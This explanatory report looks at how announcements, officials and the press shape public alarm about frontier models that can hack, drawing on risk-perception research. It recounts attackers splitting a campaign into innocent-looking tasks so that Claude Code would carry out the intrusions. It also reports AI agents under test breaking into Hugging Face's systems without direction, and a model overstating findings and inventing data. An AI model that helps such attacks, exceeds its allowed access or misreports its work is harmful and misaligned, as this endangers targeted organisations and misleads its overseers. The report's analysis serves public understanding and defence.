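# Public perception of AI-driven cyber threats: how company announcements, officials and the press shape alarm about frontier models

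## What is announced, and who reacts to it?

During 2026, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, repeatedly told the public that their newest models can break into software. The same models also write essays and ordinary business code. A dangerous-capability announcement is a company's public statement that its model can do something that could cause serious harm. Often the company then makes a restricted release, giving the model only to selected users because of what others might do with it.

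The best-known case is the American company Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers could exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work through a programme also called Project Glasswing, but did not make it generally available. Within days, the chair of the US Federal Reserve had warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model, according to Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Hardly anyone outside the programme could yet check what the model did.

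### How a flaw becomes an attack or a fix

Large programs contain mistakes, some of which are vulnerabilities. One of Anthropic's examples had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the software's makers did not know about it. The term also covers vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting when they become public, before a fix exists.

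The number of vulnerabilities a company reports finding is not the number of working attacks. An attacker also needs an exploit, a method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack a system, and one vulnerability is often not enough to build one. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview had to link several vulnerabilities to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

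What happens after a flaw is found depends on who finds it first. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, describes the usual process when the finder is honest. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software, sometimes through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for valid reports. The finder commonly waits a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing any details. An authorised body, which may be the vendor itself, gives the flaw a number in an international list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). It publishes the entry once the flaw becomes public, usually together with a patch, the change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

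Publishing a flaw tells administrators what to fix and attackers where to look. Mosk cites research from 2012 which found that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. A patch protects users only once they install it, and this is the step about which least is known. Mosk points out that a vendor's fix does not show whether or when anyone applied it. In *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter published by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the signatories acknowledge that some systems can't be patched without disrupting essential services, and advise their owners to put other barriers around them.

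If an attacker finds the flaw first, the attack comes before the report. After someone detects such an attack, the flaw stays open for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34, according to other work that Mosk cites. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority of these flaws stay open much longer.

Few vulnerabilities are known to be exploited. Mosk assembled about 177,000 flaws published since January 2024, and attackers are known to have exploited about 1% of them within two or three months of publication. For the large American firms that joined Project Glasswing, the rate before the launch was 1.8% within two months, which fits attackers' preference for widely used products. The true rates may be higher, because the catalogues behind them list only the exploitation that someone noticed and reported. Even 1% of 177,000 is more than a thousand flaws. But a reader who takes a headline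 about "thousands of vulnerabilities" to mean thousands of break-ins is greatly overestimating the number.

### Capability, threat and risk

Reports about hacking models tend to run together a capability, a threat and a risk.

A capability is what a model does in a test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for staging attacks. It did better than any earlier model, but the ranges had no staff watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

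A threat here means someone able and willing to use a capability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term more broadly in its glossary, as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. Some versions of the entry add the potential for a "threat source" to exploit a particular vulnerability. Evidence of a threat comes from observing attackers, not from laboratory scores. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) provides such evidence. It describes how a group tricked Anthropic's Claude Code tool into trying to enter roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic labels the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. People chose the targets, and the AI did most of the work after that. It succeeded in a small number of cases, and its output sometimes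 included made-up passwords or supposedly stolen secrets that were already public.

Risk is the harm one should expect after defences have done what they can. NIST's glossary defines it as a function of how bad an event would be and how likely it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats an AI model's capabilities as sources of risk, with risk arising only when they meet attackers and vulnerable systems. The same model can therefore pose very different risks to a bank with a round-the-clock security team and a small water utility with old software. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) expects targets like the utility to suffer most, because skilled attackers used to find them not worth the effort and automation reduces that effort. Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, told the US Congress that cyber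 risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate", and in the same passage that the threat is real.

These definitions are hard to apply when no person directs an attack. In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) were taking a hacking test at OpenAI when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human attacker had directed them to do it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that public debate increasingly describes such capabilities in terms of what the machine intends. The paper treats the July failure largely as a problem of containment, which any organisation can work on without owning a frontier model. OpenAI now plans for both malicious users and models that take unauthorised actions with no malicious user present, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) lists as separate dangers. The second danger depends on which systems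 the model could reach, not on whether someone is willing to attack.

### The main announcements

Companies were withholding models on safety grounds before the claims about hacking emerged. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a program that continued any text in fluent English. It listed misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing as risks, but not breaking into software.

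The 2026 ratings "High" and "Critical" are levels on OpenAI's own scale, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) described High as good enough at coding and reasoning to meaningfully enable real harm, and reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" that level. OpenAI was more guarded in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), where it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but was treating it as High because it could not rule this out. A model reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out this level for its Astra model, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber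 capabilities* (2026), and it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

The open letter came between those two dates, and Axios covered it under the headline *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

| Date | Announcement | Main claim | Basis | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Feb 2019 | OpenAI: GPT-2 | Fluent machine text could serve deception and abuse | Company's tests and samples | Public got a much smaller version |
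| 13 Nov 2025 | Anthropic: GTG-1002 report | Spies used Claude Code against about thirty targets | Company's investigation of real attacks | Attackers already had access |
| 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | "High" as a precaution | Company's tests, inconclusive | Customers, with safeguards |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | Thousands of zero-days found | Findings by company and partners | Selected organisations |
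| 27 Aug 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and over 100 others: open letter | Attacks will spread widely in the coming months | Forecast, without test data | No model involved |
| 1 Sep 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" threshold met | Company's benchmarks and expert assessments | Selected testers first for advanced hacking functions |

Only the GTG-1002 report concerns attacks that had already taken place. The rest are forecasts or claims about what a model can do, so the six entries in the table don't form a single progression.

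### Who reacts

Officials have the hardest job, since they may have to act before anyone has tested the claim. Meserole argues that they should also have been better prepared, because the hacking skills of the 2026 models followed a trend that had been visible for nearly two years and policymakers knew little about it. Officials can also affect which models are available. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline.

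Security practitioners, the people who run and test defences, did not all favour caution. More than 100 experts and industry leaders asked the government to withdraw those controls, arguing that the controls could help America's adversaries, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. The signatories included representatives of Nvidia, a launch partner in Project Glasswing, so expertise and commercial interest are not easy to separate here.

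Investors read the same texts for what they imply about spending. Paladin Capital Group (2026), which invests in AI and cybersecurity firms, applauded the open letter within days. Such a fund gains if organisations buy more protection. Its judgement may still be right, but this financial interest is a reason to look for support elsewhere.

Journalists have to condense all of this, usually on the day, and the general public mostly relies on their version. People cannot test or restrict a model, but they decide whether to install the updates on their own phones and computers, so what they conclude from the coverage has some practical effect.

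Different audiences can react differently to the same announcement. A day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the general reaction was a mix of amazement and concern, while academics who specialize in language processing reacted mostly negatively. Some of them thought the model was nothing special and the press should not be covering it.

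### When does a reaction fit the evidence?

Alarm and reassurance are justified when they match the evidence about a model's capability, who has access to it, how attackers use such tools and what defences they face. The British ranges had no defenders, so UK AISI's result leaves open whether Mythos Preview could beat good defences. It does not support the argument that real companies are safe, and it gives no reassurance to organisations with poor defences. The open letter's prediction that attacks will spread within months may well be right, but the letter includes no data that would let a reader check the timing.

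The test applies to claims, not decisions, so a regulator who prepares for the worst while admitting that proof is missing has not exaggerated. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex passes for the same reason, if it is judged by the system card rather than the chief executive's post.

Restricted release makes the test much harder to apply because very few people can run the model. In April, Mythos Preview was available to twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations. Government testers in Britain and the United States also evaluated it, but independent researchers who live on bug bounties had no access. Much of the proof is also dangerous to publish. Anthropic could not describe unpatched flaws, so for many of them it released a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Once the document is published, anyone can recompute the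 string and confirm that the document has not changed. Until then, outsiders cannot use the string to judge whether the flaw is real or serious.

Published scores also have problems. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It sensibly built a private replacement from 20 more recent flaws, though outsiders cannot rerun that test. The published results also describe Astra with the access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders, not the version most customers use.

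Testers can also underestimate a model by failing to draw out all it can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites reports that outsiders using better supporting software got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found. Evidence from real attacks is also hard to interpret, because investigators can rarely be confident that AI, rather than something else, explains a change in what attackers do.

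A quiet period after a restricted release is hard to interpret, because few attacks would follow whether the model was dangerous and the restriction worked or the maker had exaggerated. Telling the two apart takes evidence from inside the programme, or wider access, and both arrive late. OpenAI released a larger GPT-2 three months after announcing the model and shared still larger versions with selected partners. When it launched Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days, and it did not expand its scheme for giving qualifying security professionals access to its strongest models until 6 October 2026, six months after the launch. Officials and investors reacted in April, before either the report or the wider access was available.

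## What makes people fear a cyber threat more, or less, than the evidence supports?

Most people who reacted to Mythos Preview in April 2026 could judge it only from Anthropic's description, other people's accounts of that description, and what they already believed about hackers and AI. Psychologists and communication scholars have studied people in this position since the 1970s, mostly in cases involving nuclear power, disease and foreign policy. Their work helps explain why people can fear some hazards far more than the evidence supports, yet tolerate others that kill thousands. Very little of it concerns AI, so applying it to models that can hack means inferring from other dangers.

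### The wording of a threat

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of an event and making them prominent, in a way that suggests what the problem is, what caused it, how bad it is and what someone should do about it. His example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Reporters picked out civil wars abroad as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as aggressors and treated American support for the other side as the solution.

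The same analysis applies to Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing. In the announcement, the problem is that widely used software contains thousands of serious flaws, the cause of the urgency is that AI models can now find them, and the remedy is to give the model to selected defenders first. Another writer could have started from the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and told a story about neglected software, with more money for maintenance as the remedy. Both accounts would be accurate, but they would lead readers to worry about different things.

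Entman illustrates the power of wording with an experiment that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Although B would also save 200 people on average, 72% of participants chose A. In a second experiment, the researchers described the same programmes by how many people would die. With one, 400 people would die for certain. With the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

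That result is about a made-up disease that nobody had an opinion on beforehand. Frames influence people less reliably outside the laboratory, and Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers. People miss or reject ideas that don't fit what they already believe. The language researchers who were not alarmed by GPT-2 in 2019 had read the same announcement as everyone else. So a count of frightening headlines measures what editors published, but finding out what the public believed requires separate evidence.

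What a text leaves out also affects how readers see a threat. According to Entman, American news before the 1991 Gulf War presented a choice between war now and sanctions first, and hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. He argues that journalists can follow every rule of objective reporting and still pass on one side's frame, because a few scattered opposing facts do not amount to a second interpretation. By that reasoning, quoting one sceptic near the end of a story about a dangerous new model does not give readers another way to interpret it.

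### Dread and unfamiliarity

Some hazards frighten people however they are described. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of activities and technologies on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly they seemed. Factor analysis, which groups ratings that tend to rise and fall together, reduced most of the variation to two factors. One was dread, which is high for hazards that feel uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and imposed on people without their consent. The other was unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood.

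Dread was more closely linked to perceived risk. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' ratings followed estimates of yearly deaths much more closely. In one study of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

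Experts usually calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it does, which treats a rare disaster and a common small accident as equal if the products match. This calculation ignores whether people chose the danger, so laypeople who object to one that others have imposed on them are not being foolish or miscalculating.

A hacking model easily counts as an unfamiliar risk because it is new, few people understand it, and nobody can see it work. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, says that people fear a risk more when it is hard to understand, and more still when it is invisible. Whether people also dread the model depends on the consequence they associate with it. An announcement about software flaws can make a reader think of a stolen password, which is a nuisance, or of a hospital without power, which is frightening.

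The same findings imply that some cyber risks get too little attention. Nieman Reports points out that people fear plane crashes more than heart disease, although heart disease kills far more people, one at a time. Old flaws that small companies never patched are also familiar and undramatic, and they harm many victims separately, so Slovic's results suggest that people underrate the danger.

### How a warning grows or shrinks on the way

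Most people hear about a risk third or fourth hand. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. They compared the process to an electronic relay, in which each "station" receives a message, strengthens some parts, weakens others, adds or drops a few, and passes on the result. Their stations include the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, the news media, activist groups and a person's friends. Anyone who receives the message may become a station.

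OpenAI included doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex's "High" rating in the system card, but its chief executive left that doubt out of his post before any journalist had reported the claim.

Kasperson and colleagues name four qualities of information that can enlarge a risk: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and the symbols attached to it. They cite research suggesting that the quantity of reporting shaped how people understood Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had an accident in 1979, and Love Canal, a neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump. A columnist at TechCentral.ie reports that George Gaskell of the London School of Economics reached a similar conclusion in 1999, finding that the volume of coverage, and not the underlying risk, predicted public fear. This adds only a little support, because the account is second-hand and the columnist is arguing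 that technology panics usually pass.

When experts argue in public, people become less sure that anyone understands the hazard, and they trust official spokespersons less. Kasperson and colleagues expect this to increase concern among people who were already afraid. A researcher who publicly challenges a company's claims may therefore alarm some of the people she meant to reassure.

They also explain why the size of an accident is a poor guide to how people react. A train crash that kills many people may disturb few beyond the victims' families, because people understand trains. A small accident in a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if it suggests that worse is coming. Slovic had called this an event's signal value. The old OpenBSD flaw would have interested specialists if a person had found it, but because a model did, it was also a sign of what other models might soon find.

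Reactions then have consequences of their own, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples from a stone in a pond. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of a contaminated cheese in the 1980s, rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide sales of that type of cheese, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter. Sometimes the response adds to the danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although stopping and starting are the riskiest stages of running one. Similarly, a frightened software operator could add to the danger by rushing to install an untested patch on a system that runs an essential service.

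Passing on information about a risk can also make it seem smaller than it is. The paper's examples are indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which were well documented but drew little public interest at the time. Kasperson and colleagues add that people need to discount some risks, because nobody could get through a day while attending to every hazard.

This framework's weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome. Its creators called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which risks grow and which shrink. They also deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, which makes it hard to justify calling the public too frightened. One can still ask whether a particular belief agrees with the evidence. For example, someone who mistakes thousands of flaws for thousands of break-ins is wrong on any theory of risk.

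### Hacking as a matter of survival

Officials and the press can make a problem seem exceptional by the way they talk about security. Scholars of international relations known as the Copenhagen School call this securitization. A speaker claims that something's survival is threatened, and if the audience agrees, it accepts emergency measures that would otherwise break the rules. In 1998 the School did not think hacking deserved separate treatment. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, argued that governments had since proved the School wrong, citing an American commission on critical infrastructure, a presidential strategy and a NATO-backed defence centre in Estonia.

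They identify three habits that they consider especially marked in talk about cyber security:

- Hypersecuritization is the use of scenarios in which a damaged network brings down banks, power and the armed forces in quick succession. No event on that scale had ever happened. Cold War planners could at least refer to Hiroshima, while cyber planners had to borrow comparisons such as Pearl Harbor.
- Everyday security practices connect the disaster to ordinary experience. Someone whose credit card a thief has used online may find it easier to believe that foreign hackers could loot a bank.
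- Technification is the treatment of a question as one for technical experts only. It makes the warning look politically neutral, and it discourages everyone else from arguing with it.

Hansen and Nissenbaum deliberately removed exaggeration from the definition of hypersecuritization. They argue that the absence of a past catastrophe makes the warnings easy to mock but also makes ignoring them look like a terrible gamble. Technification matters most for dangerous-capability announcements, because even technically skilled outsiders often have to take the company's tests on trust.

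Hansen and Nissenbaum's test case is Estonia in 2007. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic and put those of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks out of action. The New York Times called it "the first real war in cyberspace". Estonia's NATO allies sent experts but did not treat the incident as an armed attack. Nobody could trace it to an official Russian source, the attackers had not disabled power or transport, and nobody had died. Although the allies only half believed the claim of war, it still changed institutions. Within about a year, NATO had adopted a cyber defence policy and supported the new centre in Tallinn. Hansen and Nissenbaum studied speeches and newspapers and did not survey anyone, so the case does not show how frightened ordinary people were.

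### Cyber-doom rhetoric and its tactics

Cyber-doom rhetoric presents hacking as a coming catastrophe, usually by comparing it to war or disaster. The phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" dates from 1991, and in 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". In February 2015 the director of the National Security Agency said the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, a film studio, had been one. The top US intelligence official told Congress twice in 2015 that such scenarios did not reflect the real threats.

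Lawson, a communication scholar, argues that cyber-doom rhetoric persists partly because advocates believe fear persuades. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, he observes that they rely on doom scenarios to motivate action even though it remains unclear who is threatening what. He names four tactics they use.

Conflation means treating different things as if they were one, as when the flooding of Estonian websites was called "war" and "terrorism". With AI models, the usual mistake is to treat finding a flaw, building an exploit and breaking into a defended company as the same thing.

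Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving the attacker, target or date vague, so that listeners fill the gap with their own fears and nobody can later prove the speaker wrong. The August 2026 open letter is vague about timing, but outsiders can't tell whether that is a tactic or plain uncertainty, so calling it strategic would require evidence of intent.

Appropriation means using events that had other causes or meanings to support a cyber warning. Speakers have compared possible hacks to the 11 September attacks, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Lawson also mentions an expert who refused to believe that certain incidents were not cyberattacks.

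Determinism assumes that the technology settles the outcome. *American Blackout*, a 2013 National Geographic Channel drama, relies on this assumption. A hack cuts off the electricity, and within days there is looting, rioting and death. Applied to AI, determinism means assuming that what a model can do in a test will happen in the real world, without considering the defenders, the attackers' motives or the time between the test and an attack.

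A warning can be true even if it contains all four, and a careful speaker who avoids them can still be wrong.

### Does frightening people work?

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to persuade people to act. In the model that most researchers use, it has to convince people that the threat is serious, that it could happen to them, that the recommended action works, and that they can carry it out. If it convinces them only of the first two, they may try to reduce their fear instead of the danger, for instance by refusing to think about the threat.

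In 2016, Lawson, Yeo, Yu and Greene applied this model to reactions to *American Blackout*. They collected 16,501 tweets with the programme's hashtag and coded a random tenth of them. About 36% of the coded tweets expressed a sense of being at risk and 26% a sense that the threat was severe, but only 20% mentioned any response. None of the 1,649 coded tweets mentioned anything an individual could do beforehand, and 99.1% contained no hint that the writer could cope.

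This evidence is weaker than the paper's concern about doom scenarios might suggest. The study had no comparison group that watched a calmer programme, about 70% of the tweets repeated other people's, and a short joke about body bags is not evidence of what its writer would do in a blackout. The study does show that viewers who tweeted talked about the disaster and hardly mentioned preventing it, which was also true of the programme.

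The strongest evidence that fear appeals work comes from a meta-analysis by Wilson, Albarracín and colleagues (2015), which pooled the results of 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. On average, fear appeals had a modest effect, moving attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. About 58% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had seen the frightening message would be further in the recommended direction than a randomly chosen person who had not. In PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015), Albarracín said the team had found no identifiable circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

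That contradicts the general claim that too much fear paralyses people. But the meta-analysis also found larger effects when the message included advice on what to do, and when people needed to act only once. An AI company's announcement comes close to the least favourable combination, because it usually gives ordinary readers nothing to do, and a precaution such as updating software has to be repeated.

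It is also unclear how far findings about other dangers apply to hacking. In *Cyber security fear appeals* (2020), Renaud and Dupuis reviewed the wider research and found that researchers disagree about whether using fear in warnings is advisable. Studies report that it works in some areas, such as health and personal care, and fails in others, such as climate change and drunk driving. Renaud and Dupuis conclude that nobody knows which of these cyber security resembles.

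In a survey experiment, *Cyberattacks, Cyber Threats, and Attitudes toward Cybersecurity Policies* (2021), Snider, Shandler and colleagues showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of attacks on national infrastructure, some lethal and some not. Exposure increased support for strict cybersecurity rules by making people feel more threatened. People who saw lethal attacks leaned towards rules obliging the government to alert citizens, while those who saw non-lethal ones gave more support to government oversight. The study measured opinions just after the broadcast, so it does not show whether the effects lasted or changed people's behaviour.

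### Repeated warnings and false alarms

Companies and officials have been issuing warnings of this kind for years, and people may start to ignore them if too many turn out to be false alarms. The best data on whether this happens come from tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many warnings and about three-quarters of them are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that expected deaths from tornadoes were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. That fits the fable of the boy who cried wolf. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in people's counties did not predict whether they would take shelter. People also believed the warnings were more accurate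 than they were. The survey relies on what people say they do, and the casualty study can't observe why anyone failed to shelter. False alarms probably do some harm, but less predictably than the fable suggests.

A false alarm is also not always a mistake. If acting on a warning costs C and prevents a loss of L, acting makes sense whenever the probability p of the event satisfies p × L > C. When the loss is fifty times the cost, that means acting at any probability above 2%, even though about 49 out of 50 warnings issued at that threshold would be false alarms. A security team that installs a patch for a flaw nobody ever attacks may have made a good decision.

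People know by the evening whether a tornado warning was a false alarm, but a quiet period after an AI model's restricted release doesn't show whether the warning about it was justified. The public therefore has no reliable count of false alarms about AI. People who remember the GPT-2 warning may count it as one and discount later claims about hacking, even though that warning was not about hacking.

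One remedy with some experimental support is to include probabilities in warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants used temperature forecasts to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to how well they followed the advice, but giving them the probability of freezing improved both how well they followed it and the quality of their decisions. An AI company applying this would state how likely the harm is and by when, which would also let critics check the forecast. Most of the announcements in 2026 were not that precise.

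### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Another objection to dramatic warnings is that hypothetical catastrophes distract people from the damage that present systems do and paralyse efforts to address it. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make this argument about AI in general in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, but they do not test it. They describe the alarm as a moral panic, meaning public outrage far greater than the harm, and say the industry's own leaders have stirred it up.

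*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read news headlines. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others described its effects on society today, and others described its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every condition, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

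So worrying about one danger does not seem to make people worry less about another, at least in the minutes after they read a headline. Institutions could still be distracted, because a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a security team has a limited budget, and whatever they use on one threat is not left for others. Hoes and Gilardi measured individual opinions, so their results cannot settle whether this happens. They also did not study hacking, where catastrophic and everyday threats are often the same kind of event at different scales.

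### What to expect after an AI announcement

Taken together, this research supports some fairly definite expectations about what follows when a company says that its model can hack:

- Qualifications should disappear as the claim moves from the technical document to the executive, the headline and the minister. Coverage that kept the company's caveats would count against this.
- Reports should favour consequences that people dread, such as failing banks and power cuts, over unpatched software in small firms, even if the small firms are the likelier victims.
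- Officials should create committees, rules or programmes before anyone has settled the evidence, and these should outlast the news.
- Public arguments between experts should not calm people who are already worried.
- Public concern should rise soon after heavy coverage, with much less change in what people do, unless someone tells them what to do.

The research conflicts on the effects of frightening messages and repeated warnings. Critics of cyber-doom rhetoric expect very frightening messages to make people feel resigned, while the meta-analysis suggests such messages make people slightly more likely to act. The tornado studies give no firm reason to expect people to disbelieve a fifth warning more than the first.

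A strong public reaction does not by itself show that anyone amplified the threat, because people also become alarmed when there is good reason. A better test is to compare announcements that had similar evidence but very different amounts of coverage, or similar coverage but very different evidence. Fear that follows the coverage would support theories of amplification, while fear that follows the evidence would suggest that the public judges threats better than those theories imply.

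## What do AI companies say when they announce a dangerous hacking capability?

In most announcements of a dangerous hacking capability, AI companies make a claim about what a model can do, give some evidence, explain why they are not publishing the rest, and describe a remedy they have already begun to offer. The evidence supports the claim better in some announcements than in others, sometimes even when one company published them on the same day.

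### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI claimed that GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, could write coherent paragraphs. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full one because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Security researchers use that term for reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix. The comparison was loose, because no vendor could patch GPT-2's ability to write convincing text, and waiting could only give other people time to prepare.

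The EFF, an American digital-rights group, thought the risk of cheap, realistic machine-written text deserved debate. It took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold most of the model, but it objected to the company's "hinting about dangers without backing them up".

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in steps, starting with a version of 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Six months after the announcement, it had released a version of 774 million and planned to release the full version of 1,558 million within a few more months, unless its partners' findings or actual misuse gave it a reason to stop. Neither did, and when OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no cases of anyone doing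 it. It also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and that determined people could build a similar model themselves.

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release of GPT-2 but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the release with an argument that applies whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. He argued that AI researchers would one day have to handle high-stakes work and needed past examples to learn from.

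### GTG-1002 and the 80 to 90 per cent

Anthropic's main claim in its November 2025 report on GTG-1002 was that the attack was the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention. The claim was memorable because Anthropic said AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, so it matters what "the work" included.

Anthropic applied the figure to "tactical" work in the full report, meaning the separate steps of scanning, breaking in and taking data, but to "the campaign" in a shorter web article. The campaign also required software to divide the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pass them to Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built this software and that building it was the hardest part. Anthropic based its estimate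 on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, and did not show the calculation.

In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack, which would not have gone ahead without that approval. Klein thought the same operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

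The two texts also describe Claude's mistakes differently. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed. In the web article, the company wrote more mildly that "Claude didn't always work perfectly". Anthropic corrected the article the day after publishing it, because it said the attack made thousands of requests per second when the company had meant thousands of requests, often several per second.

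Outside researchers mainly complained that they could check very little. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as network addresses) that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had given these to companies and research labs it had information-sharing agreements with, and did not want to make them public. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber defence agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the output was.

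The link to China was hard to check too. According to the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Anthropic had not explained how it reached that conclusion. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure, behaviour and targets resembled those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that it mostly worked office hours, with weekends off. He said he could not reveal everything.

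Beaumont also objected that the attackers had used ordinary tools that defenders already know how to detect. Anthropic had reported this itself, and concluded that such attacks would spread because anyone can get the tools. Both conclusions are reasonable, since existing defences may stop many of these attacks and many more people may be able to try them.

Anthropic banned the accounts, informed the authorities and the affected organisations, and advised security teams to experiment with AI for their own defence. It also explained why it still releases its models despite such attacks, arguing that the abilities the attackers used also make Claude crucial to defenders.

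### The leaked draft

The public first learned of Claude Mythos by accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported for Fortune on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft announcement and close to 3,000 other unpublished files in an online data store that anyone could search. The company's blog software made uploads public unless someone changed a setting, and Anthropic blamed "human error".

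The draft said the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and that more models would follow that "can exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". The passages Nolan quoted mention "dramatically higher scores" than the previous model's but don't give the scores. A spokesperson she asked was calmer, describing a "step change" with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity".

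The draft already included the plan that Anthropic announced in April, to give selected organisations early access so that they could strengthen their software first. It also gave the expense of running the model as another reason for a slow launch.

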